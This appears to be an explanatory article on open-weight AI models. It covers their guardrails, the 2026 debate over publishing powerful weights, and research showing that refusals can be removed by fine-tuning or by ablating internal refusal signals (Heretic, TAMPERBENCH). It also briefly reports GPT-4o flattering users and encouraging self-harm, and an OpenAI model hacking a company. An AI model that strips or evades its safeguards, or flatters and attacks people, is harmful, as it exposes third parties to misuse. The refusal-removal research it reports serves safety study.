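# Open-weight AI models and the security trade-offs of releasing weights whose guardrails can be removed

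## Open-weight models and where their guardrails sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, whether or not its training data and code are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to text. A large language model has billions of them. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi are among the best-known open-weight families. The weights of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, stay on servers belonging to the developer or a licensed host, and users send text to those servers and get text back.

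A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers train built-in guardrails into the weights, mainly by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. System-level guardrails operate outside the model and include input and output filters, monitoring, and bans on abusive accounts. A developer who publishes a model's weights lets anyone alter the built-in guardrails and gives up control of the system-level ones. In exchange, anyone with suitable hardware can inspect the model, adapt it and run it privately. Governments and companies argued through 2026 over whether this trade-off is worthwhile for the most powerful models.

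Many people call these models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. In *Beyond the Binary*, a study for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the code that processes the data, trains the model and runs it, along with details of the training data. Few large language models come with all of this, but Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025, does. Whether a model is fully open matters less for guardrails than for science, because a person who holds the weights can change the model's behaviour without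 seeing its training data.

### One harmful request, followed through both kinds of model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a program that will lock a hospital's records for ransom. On a closed service, an input filter, typically a separate classifier, first scans the request and can block it before the main model processes it. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to decline such requests. The user may get past the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose, but an output filter then checks the answer and can cut it off before the user sees it.

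The developer also knows which account sent the request. It can look for patterns across weeks of messages, close the account, or require proof of identity before granting access. And it can change the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version.

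None of these layers is dependable alone. Jailbreaks work on closed models too, and Casper and colleagues note that several experiments weakened guardrails through developers' own fine-tuning services, which train a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples. But an attacker on a closed service has to get past several layers while the developer may be watching, and a trick that works today may fail once the developer has found it.

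Now the same person types the same request into a copy of an open-weight model on their own computer. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, and an honest business may well want them, but the user decides whether to run them. Without a filter, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse. An unaltered copy with well-trained refusals will probably decline, much as it would on its developer's servers. But an attacker who controls the copy can reword the request as often as they like with nobody counting the attempts, or alter the weights until the refusals weaken or disappear. The answer then appears unfiltered, and no company has a log of it.

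The developer can publish an improved version, but the old copy still works as before. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's reversal of GPT-4o with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not recall and which had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote.

A licence may still forbid the use, and in principle the developer could sue. Özcan and colleagues doubt that this restrains users much, citing the alleged use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. Some open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1, have permissive software licences that hardly restrict use at all.

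Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company or other host rather than downloading them. The host then has much of the control that a developer has when serving its own model. Some hosts may run strict filters, and others may run none.

| Guardrail | Closed model on its developer's service | Open-weight model on another company's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | The developer runs them | The host decides whether to run any | None, unless the user adds them |
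| Trained refusals | The developer controls them | Present in the original weights; the host can alter them | Present in the original weights; the user can alter them |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer | The host | Nobody |
| Correction or withdrawal | The developer, for all users at once | The host, for its own customers | The user alone |

Hosts have the most control over access to the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even if compressed to half a byte each, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has. Anyone without a large budget therefore has to run it on someone else's servers, and the model becomes much harder to reach if a host drops it. Hosts don't have this leverage over small models, which can run on a laptop.

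### What "guardrail-light" can mean

People who call a model guardrail-light may mean that its developer released it with weak guardrails, having done little to train refusals or test for dangerous abilities. They may also mean that the guardrails, however good, are easy to remove after release. A model can have both faults. More training and testing before release can correct weak guardrails, but it does not by itself protect a model from someone who tries to remove them.

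There is little evidence that open-weight models' guardrails are weak at release. Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practice between developers. The French company Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further testing of capabilities, and Meta had released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The researchers judged that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. These findings date from July 2025 and concern testing and disclosure more than model behaviour, since a developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably without publishing anything about it.

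The case that guardrails are easy to remove is much stronger, because anyone who has a model's weights can change them. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removal burdensome. They count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's safety training, according to research cited by Özcan and colleagues, who warn that standard evaluations often miss the change. For example, a company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions may make it refuse less often without noticing.

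### Releases since 2023

Open-weight language models became widely popular with Llama, whose first two generations Meta released in 2023. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open language models, describes an early European lead that rested entirely on two Mistral models, followed by an American lead after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers. It drew worldwide attention and led other Chinese firms to publish more models. Baidu published nothing in 2024 on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, but over 100 repositories in 2025, according to Hugging Face's spring survey (2026). ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eightfold or ninefold. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total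 downloads by the end of July 2025, according to Lambert and Brand's count.

OpenAI, which had withheld the weights of GPT-3 and its successors, released the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight language model, in July 2026. Meta released the closed model Muse Spark in April 2026 and the open-weight Muse Glimmer, under the permissive Apache licence, in August. In December Amazon presented its first open-weight model, as UA.News reported in *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*.

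National labels on these models can mislead. According to Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey, as reported by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations published in the first seven months of the year were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned, and others were compressed or converted to run on particular chips. One company may therefore have trained a model to refuse harmful requests, a second altered its weights and a third offered it to users, perhaps in three countries. Casper and colleagues warn that such chains make it hard to determine who is accountable for harm.

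### How many people use them

Hugging Face published its latest survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, on 30 November 2026 (Reynolds, 2026). The site held more than 3 million public models by then, according to a Chinese news summary, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026). Developers had built more than 170,000 of them on Qwen. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had reached 2.44 million downloads, and the 30-billion-weight version of Muse Glimmer had reached 1.25 million.

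Lambert and Brand are the best source for total downloads of the main language models. They counted 2.04 billion from November 2023 to March 2026, against 339 million a year earlier. Qwen had 942 million of them and Llama 476 million. Lambert and Brand also give "over 3 billion" for the same models and period, but the lower number equals the sum of their totals for China, the United States and Europe. Some of the sixfold growth may come from a change of method, since they removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later months.

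Companies' own figures are higher. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, gave the same number as a cumulative total. The six-month figure is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's data. They recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a record pace, but six months at that pace would total less than a billion. Alibaba may be counting downloads from other platforms, or kinds of model that Lambert and Brand leave out.

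Even a careful download count is a poor measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face registers a download whenever any program requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own servers adds one. The count also excludes downloads from other libraries, such as ModelScope. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) uses internal Hugging Face data to remove duplicates, which corrects the inflation but cannot show what happens to a file after it is downloaded.

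Model size also makes download counts misleading. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. Many of the small models are used for tasks such as search and tagging. The billions of downloads reported in headlines therefore show that open models are widely used in software development, but very little about how many people run a model strong enough to help a capable attacker.

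Counts of actual traffic avoid some of these faults but have others. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, as 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. This is a rare direct comparison of open and closed models, but it covers only one company's customers. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, gets more press attention. Models from Chinese laboratories generated 73% of its tokens (words or pieces of words) in the week to 3 December 2026, the latest that UA.News cites, and models from American ones generated 19%. Yet the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, put the American share of app downloads at 81% in the third quarter. Developers looking for a good price are not typical of the public, and a model's country of origin does not determine whether its weights are open.

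### Why organisations choose them

Price comes up most often. The Chinese company Zhipu lists its open-weight GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Claude Fable 5. The saving shrinks on real work. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test that runs every model in the same agent framework, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average of $3.99 each, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41, according to results relayed by 凤凰网. A South Korean study summarised by Global Times found that Chinese models' output cost about one thirty-fourth as much as that of top-tier models, but that the advantage fell to roughly fourfold over a complete benchmark run. Cheaper models probably use more tokens to finish a job. An organisation that runs its own copy pays for hardware and staff instead of tokens.

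Privacy is a second attraction of open-weight models. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to an outside company. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative lists data privacy among the forces behind adoption, along with the ability to audit and modify a model. The same privacy is a drawback for guardrails, because the developer does not see an attacker's requests either.

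Adaptation matters to both companies and scientists. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, developers built 49.3% on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones. Researchers need weights they can inspect and keep unchanged throughout an experiment. According to a count reported by 凤凰网, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one at the latest editions of three leading machine-learning conferences.

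Independence from a supplier became a more pressing reason to use open-weight models in the summer of 2026, when a brief ban cut off overseas access to Claude Fable 5 (Business Standard, *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*). Customers abroad who relied on that model had no copy to fall back on. Governments want this independence too. Hugging Face describes public institutions that want to adapt models to local data under national law and run them on domestic hardware. Downloading another developer's weights only partly meets that goal. South Korea, whose developers rely heavily on Qwen, has put around 200 billion won (about $151 million) into a programme to train its own models.

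## Three views on releasing powerful weights

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, turned open weights into a political dispute in Washington. Moonshot began serving the model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. It was nearly as capable as the best American models. By 20 July news had spread that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). A White House official said the government had evidence of improper distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) by Moonshot, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*.

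The argument soon moved beyond Chinese models to whether anyone should publish the weights of models this capable. Some people would release them openly, some would release them once the model has passed safety tests, and some would withhold them if the model's abilities exceed some danger threshold. The disagreement concerns only the most powerful models, since hardly anyone objects to publishing a small model that sorts documents.

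### Release openly

The main statement of the case for openness is a three-page letter to American policymakers, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, published it on 24 July with 24 other companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. More than 50 companies had backed it by 28 July, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

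The signatories think US leadership in AI depends more on spreading it through the country's factories, hospitals, farms and schools than on having the single best model. Open weights help it spread because a small company or a university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They also create competition among developers and among the firms that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. A customer who holds the weights keeps control of its data and cannot become locked into one supplier.

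These economic arguments apply to models of any strength, including weak ones that nobody wants to restrict. They show that open weights are valuable, but an opponent can accept all of them and still think a particular model is too dangerous to publish. The letter's case for releasing the most powerful models therefore depends on its claims about security.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Open weights give many more defenders access to such models. This justifies publishing the weights only if defenders can't get the same help from closed models. Hugging Face gave an example in the week of the letter, according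 to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). After an OpenAI model hacked the company, Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

The signatories also argue that closed models are less safe than they look, because they can be stolen or misused and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If an economy relies on a few such models, each is a single point of failure. Open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which its defenders consider safer because anyone can inspect it.

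The comparison with software is weaker for misuse. A flaw in a web server mostly endangers the people who run the server, so they have good reason to install a fix once someone publishes it. A model that helps with attacks endangers other people, and the attacker who runs it has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Outside scrutiny can therefore improve the next model and protect honest users of the current one, but it does nothing about copies attackers already have. Weights are also much harder to read than program code, so researchers learn about a model mainly by running experiments on it.

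Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who died in November 2026, defended openness on different grounds. He wrote Heretic, a program that removes the refusals from open-weight models. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he compared an AI model to a search engine and said that criminal use was a consequence of models being tools. His main concern was that a very small number of companies decide what a model will and will not discuss, which he said created a stifling intellectual climate.

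He concluded, in the same interview, that unrestricted models would be "available to the powerful" whatever the rules for everyone else, and that this would "lock in power structure forever". He reasoned that capable AI gives power to those who can use it freely, and that the companies that train models, and the governments they work with, can always run versions without refusals. In his view, guardrails therefore restrict only the rest of the public, and the gap in power grows as the technology improves. According to tv3.lt's *DI tyrėjas rastas negyvas kraujo klane*, Weidmann wrote in his last post, on 28 November, that control over one's models would gradually become a question of free thought rather than free speech, and that people would come to see the world through AI.

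Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion with more sympathy for the state. Speaking to Interconnects, a publication on open models, he predicted a decades-long struggle over AI in which governments would have legitimate security concerns but also a bad motive, the desire for power. He called open weights the "insurance policy" in that struggle, because people could still build on them if governments or companies restricted everything else.

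The argument from power is strongest against letting a handful of companies or one government control all capable AI. It is weaker as a case for removing every guardrail. An unrestricted copy of a small model gives a person little power over a company with a data centre, but it may give a violent person more power over their neighbours. Weidmann's conclusion holds only if the benefit of spreading power exceeds the harm that some of the people who gain it will do.

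The letter's signatories do not share all of Weidmann's reasoning. They defend openness partly because it helps people build better safeguards, whereas he wrote software to remove safeguards and objected to companies imposing them.

### Release once tested

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*, a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He then distinguished two dangers that he thought the debate had confused.

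He is more afraid that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. That risk exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He does think open weights may be riskier here, because developers lose control of them. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

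Amodei proposed three measures in place of a ban. First, the United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against smuggling. Second, it should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Third, all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to undergo safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He favoured proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities.

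He wants testing to determine whether open weights increase the danger and whether developers can reduce it. He pointed to recent research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. He also accepted that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought this was possible, at least for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

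Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected two of its claims as he understood them: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in each case. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, to illustrate how much work that takes.

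The signatories had been more cautious than this summary suggests. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that open models broaden defensive capability, but not that defenders would always gain more than attackers. The two sides are closer on the facts than the exchange implies, and they differ more over what to do while the facts are uncertain. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which suggests they would act once there is evidence that harm has occurred. Amodei wants evidence before release, because a developer cannot take the weights back if evidence of harm emerges later.

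He does not say what should happen to a model that fails. A closed model that gives dangerous help in a test may still pass once its developer adds filters and monitoring, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on those. If testers judge each model in the form an attacker could use, the same standard could allow a closed model and block an equally capable open one. Mandatory testing would then in effect ban open weights above a certain level of ability, even though no one had voted for a ban.

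In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations propose releasing models in tiers. An assessment would establish how capable a model is and what risks follow at that level, then whether developers can release the weights safely under current conditions or which further safeguards they would need. More advanced models would face stricter conditions. For some future models, only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes, much as hospitals and researchers restrict access to medical databases.

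"Current conditions" matters in the proposal because the safety of a release depends on society's defenses as well as on the model. Özcan and colleagues want companies that make DNA to order to screen requests more rigorously, and operators of power grids and nuclear facilities to strengthen their cybersecurity. If society becomes better protected, a model that was too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable the next. They also want more investment in guardrails that survive tampering, and think it is too early to dismiss the methods that critics have found inadequate.

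Their example of what happens without common standards is OpenAI's gpt-oss. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the model for more safety tests. It fine-tuned a copy to perform malicious tasks, which is a good way to find out what an attacker could do with the weights. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and then published the weights. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

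OpenAI was judging marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. This is a sensible measure for one release, since withholding a model achieves little if attackers can download an equivalent. But Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline shifts with each release. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to what an attacker can do. Ten releases, each compared with the one before, could add 63% altogether without breaking the rule. A fixed standard avoids this problem, but it could also forbid a release that would change nothing because a rival's model is already available.

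### Who stands to gain

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, accused those who support tighter scrutiny of serving their own interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarised his charge as regulatory capture, meaning that rules meant to improve safety could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. After Anthropic declined to sign the letter, he and others said the company was lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors that threaten the closed-model business, according to Shepard and Eastland.

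Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it sells access to closed models, and free or cheap alternatives limit what it can charge. Amodei replied that a ban on American businesses using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition, but that he had never sought one. He also cited his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published six months earlier, as evidence that he had held the same position before Kimi K3 appeared.

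This answers the accusation that Amodei wants a ban, but Anthropic still has a commercial interest in what he proposes. Fewer chips for China would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and a crackdown on distillation would make its models harder to imitate. Testing would cost every developer of capable models money, which an established company can afford more easily than a new one. The exemption for weaker models reduces that disadvantage, but not for a small developer that catches up with the leaders. None of this shows that Amodei's concerns are insincere or mistaken.

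The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run AI, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in a report on the letter. That week, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also said that wider use of capable models, open or closed, increases demand for Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests a less obvious benefit. If many organisations train and run models, none may be large enough to design its own chips, so all remain Nvidia's customers. Artzi is scornful of both sides' motives but still thinks a variety of models could reduce the concentration of power.

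Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. AsiaOne reported that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, a US military contractor, had publicly argued that open models running in customers' own data centres would help control the cost of AI. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, so this is true at most of models the signatories had built themselves.

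The two sides' interests conflict most directly over chips. The American government allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers with a 25% surcharge, and some shipments went out in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. An American official called the quantity shipped trivial. Amodei would end these sales, so Nvidia has a reason to resist his programme that is unrelated to open weights.

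However, a company's commercial interest is a poor guide to whether it signed. On the day of the letter, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown, and none of the three had signed. Three days later, Anthropic was the only one of them that still had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By signing, OpenAI and Google opposed restrictions that would have favoured their closed models. They gave up little, since the letter does not commit anyone to publish anything and OpenAI also has an open-weight model.

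### Withhold above a danger threshold

In July 2026, Adam Hadley, who founded and runs Tech Against Terrorism, argued for sometimes withholding weights. He distinguished what a model can do from what it will do. A model's abilities set the upper limit on how much it could help a terrorist, and they grow with every generation. The knowledge of chemistry that makes a model useful to a student could also make it useful to a bomb-maker, so developers cannot simply stop models from becoming capable. How much help a terrorist actually gets therefore depends on guardrails.

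Anthropic could withdraw access to Claude Fable 5 when the American government judged the model a security concern, which Hadley gives as an example of control over a closed model. Nobody can do this once weights are published. If the model's guardrails can also be removed, as Hadley thinks is probably true of every open-weight model, anyone who can run it will permanently have access to its full abilities. He calls this potentially catastrophic.

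Hadley thinks the size of the largest models gives only limited protection. An individual cannot run Kimi K3 at home, but someone with enough servers could remove its guardrails and offer the result over the internet from a country that permits it, so customers would need only an account. He also stresses how little anyone knows about whether the newest large models resist the removal of their guardrails. He believes a competent team could find out in a few weeks, but he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

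Hadley therefore wants developers to try to remove their own guardrails before release and to publish the results. If the guardrails come off and the model is highly capable, he writes, a controlled release or no release may be the right response. He still considers open models among the most valuable developments in AI and expects the field's future to depend on them. He wants engineers to build refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would destroy the abilities that made the model worth taking. Until they succeed, his test would rule out open release for almost any model whose abilities exceed the threshold, because he expects nearly every open-weight model to have removable guardrails.

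Elizabeth Seger, who directs technology policy at the British think tank Demos, had examined the same choice in the 2023 paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Her interviewer in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* said the key question is when the harms of releasing some models seriously outweigh the benefits, and whether anyone can anticipate that change in time. Seger and her co-authors accepted that openness had usually done more good than harm. But they argued that some highly capable models of the near future might be exceptions, and that developers should not release those openly, at least at first. They also looked for other ways to achieve the aims of openness, such as giving outside researchers access while keeping the weights private.

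The words "at least at first" point to the logic behind the whole position. A developer who withholds weights can publish them later, but one who publishes them cannot reverse the decision. Waiting is therefore valuable if it brings useful information. Suppose a release would bring a benefit B, and that there is a probability p that the model proves dangerous and causes harm H. If waiting a year would reveal which kind of model it is, at the cost of losing a benefit d from the delay, then waiting is the better choice when

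p × (H − B) > (1 − p) × d.

If a model has a 1 in 50 chance of being dangerous, delaying its release is justified only if the harm would exceed the benefit by more than 49 times the loss from the delay. A pandemic could easily be that harmful, but a modest increase in online fraud might not be, which is one reason people who worry about different harms disagree about the same model.

The calculation also shows two weak points in the argument. The argument assumes that a year of waiting would reveal the danger, but that will happen only if somebody runs the right tests in the meantime. It also assumes that the decision is the developer's alone, although a rival may publish an equivalent model a few months later. If that is 90% likely, withholding prevents only about a tenth of the expected harm, apart from any benefit of the delay. The delay may be valuable if defenders use it to repair software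 or prepare treatments, but a developer can gain little more than time unless its competitors also hold back.

Weidmann feared that restricting models would entrench the powerful for good, so he thought withholding weights was not safely reversible either. A developer could still publish its weights after ten years of restriction, but by then the companies or governments that had controlled AI might be too strong for publication to matter. Hadley's case is stronger for delaying one dangerous model by months than for a permanent system of control, because a short delay entrenches very little. The case for caution about a permanent system also depends on who would set the threshold and whether they could move it to suit themselves.

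### Shared premises and disputed facts

All of these people accept that nobody can recall weights once they are public. The signatories say so in their letter, Amodei and Hadley build their proposals on it, and Weidmann's software depended on it. They all see real benefits in open-weight models, and none of them wants to ban such models as a category. The letter's signatories also support rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Weidmann is the exception, since he doubted that anyone should decide for the public what a model may say.

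The positions also overlap. The strictest tier that Özcan and colleagues describe keeps weights from the general public, which is close to Hadley's controlled release. Amodei's tests could lead to the same result. The signatories object to "premature" restrictions, which leaves room for later ones. Whether the positions move closer together or further apart depends mostly on factual questions.

Everyone agrees that people can remove guardrails, but researchers have to measure how many resources this takes and how much of a model's ability survives. Hadley would have less reason to withhold the largest models if removal took a lot of resources or badly damaged them. If removal takes few resources and leaves their abilities intact, developers cannot keep a promise that trained refusals will make open weights safe.

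Weidmann's comparison with a search engine holds only if an unguarded model adds little to what people can already find or do. Hadley's own pilot test of 27 models contradicts this, since about a third of responses gave more help than an ordinary search, though a helpful response does not necessarily lead to a successful attack. If unguarded models help attackers a lot, that would support holding back the most capable ones. The economic benefits cited by the letter's signatories would be a stronger argument for release if the models help attackers only a little, because there would be less risk to outweigh them.

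The effect of wide access on attackers and defenders may vary by field. A company can fix a software flaw within days of finding it, while a new vaccine takes far longer to reach everyone who needs it. Amodei could therefore be right about biology and the signatories right about cybersecurity. But a developer publishes one set of weights for every use, so a model that benefits defenders in one field may carry an unacceptable risk in another.

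Better engineering could reduce the disagreement. If guardrails stayed in place after release, more open-weight models could pass Amodei's tests, and Hadley would have the deeply built refusal he wants. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model would have a similar effect, provided the model kept its useful abilities and users could not easily add the knowledge back. Neither approach would satisfy Weidmann, who objects to other people choosing the limits.

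Finally, a threshold works only if developers in several countries observe it. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to include China, and the signatories warn that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. If a comparable model will appear elsewhere within months, an American developer that withholds its weights gives up most of the benefits of release for a short delay. The delay could last long enough for defenders to use it if governments can agree on common tests, or if hosts and chip suppliers can limit who runs the largest models.

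## How easily guardrails are removed and how widely modified copies circulate

Removing a model's refusals usually takes little computing power and leaves most of its abilities intact, because the abilities and the refusals come from different stages of training. In the main stage, the model is trained to predict an enormous amount of text, and information about subjects such as chemistry or computer networks ends up spread across billions of weights. The developer adds refusals later, with far less training, which makes the model decline certain requests but does not erase what it learned about those subjects.

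The habit of refusing, learned in safety training, can also be quite separate from the rest of what a model does. Arditi and colleagues found that refusals depend largely on a single pattern in a model's internal activity. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) built on that work and found that models scored about the same on tests of hazardous knowledge before and after their refusals were removed. It concluded that developers' safety training had mostly changed how the models use their knowledge.

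Removing refusals does not give a model new knowledge. If the original model lacked a fact or learned it wrongly, the modified copy will have the same gap or error but will answer more readily. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how readily a model complies with harmful requests and how capable it remains.

### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

Until recently, each research group tested tampering with its own attacks and scores, so nobody could compare the results. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. The other five were versions of one Llama model that researchers had specially hardened.

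Two of the nine kinds of attack imitate a company adapting a model for harmless work. Six fine-tune the model on various forms of harmful material. The last interferes with the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 variations and kept the most damaging one, much as a determined attacker would.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. The grader does not check whether the instructions would work, so a fluent answer full of errors can still score well.

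The researchers used 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, to measure how much ability each model lost, and counted an attack only if the model's score fell by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because removing a model's guardrails can easily damage its abilities, leaving it willing to answer anything but of little use. When the researchers dropped the limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B produced a model that looked very harmful but answered only 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%. General knowledge is only one kind of ability, but when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by a tenth or more, its scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions usually did too.

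Every model failed against at least one attack. The worst score for each was above 0.74, and for the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights it was between 0.86 and 0.90. These ordinary models averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across all the malicious attacks, so an attacker would not have needed to pick the best method. The hardened versions did little better, except for one that had lost much of its ability before anyone attacked it.

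Harmless adaptation did less damage, but it still weakened refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two kinds of tampering that imitate it.

Some of the high scores are less alarming than they look because the models had weak guardrails before the attack. Several of the 16 ordinary models were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants and rarely refuse requests. The finished Mistral 7B model also had weak guardrails at release. It scored 0.64 before any tampering, so the attack accounts for less of its final score of 0.90 than it would in a model that had refused reliably.

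The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, each higher than the 8-billion-weight model from the same family. Larger size did not protect the models in these tests, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### The gap between a guarded and an unguarded model

Dombrowski and colleagues, of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, studied how much more dangerous a model could be without its refusals. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to answer harmful requests with accurate, usable instructions. The safety gap is the difference in this ability between the model as released and the same model without its guardrails.

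A direct test would need realistic questions about weapons, with correct answers to mark against. The researchers knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be dangerous. They used an estimate instead:

effective dangerous capability = share of hazardous-knowledge questions answered correctly × share of harmful requests answered

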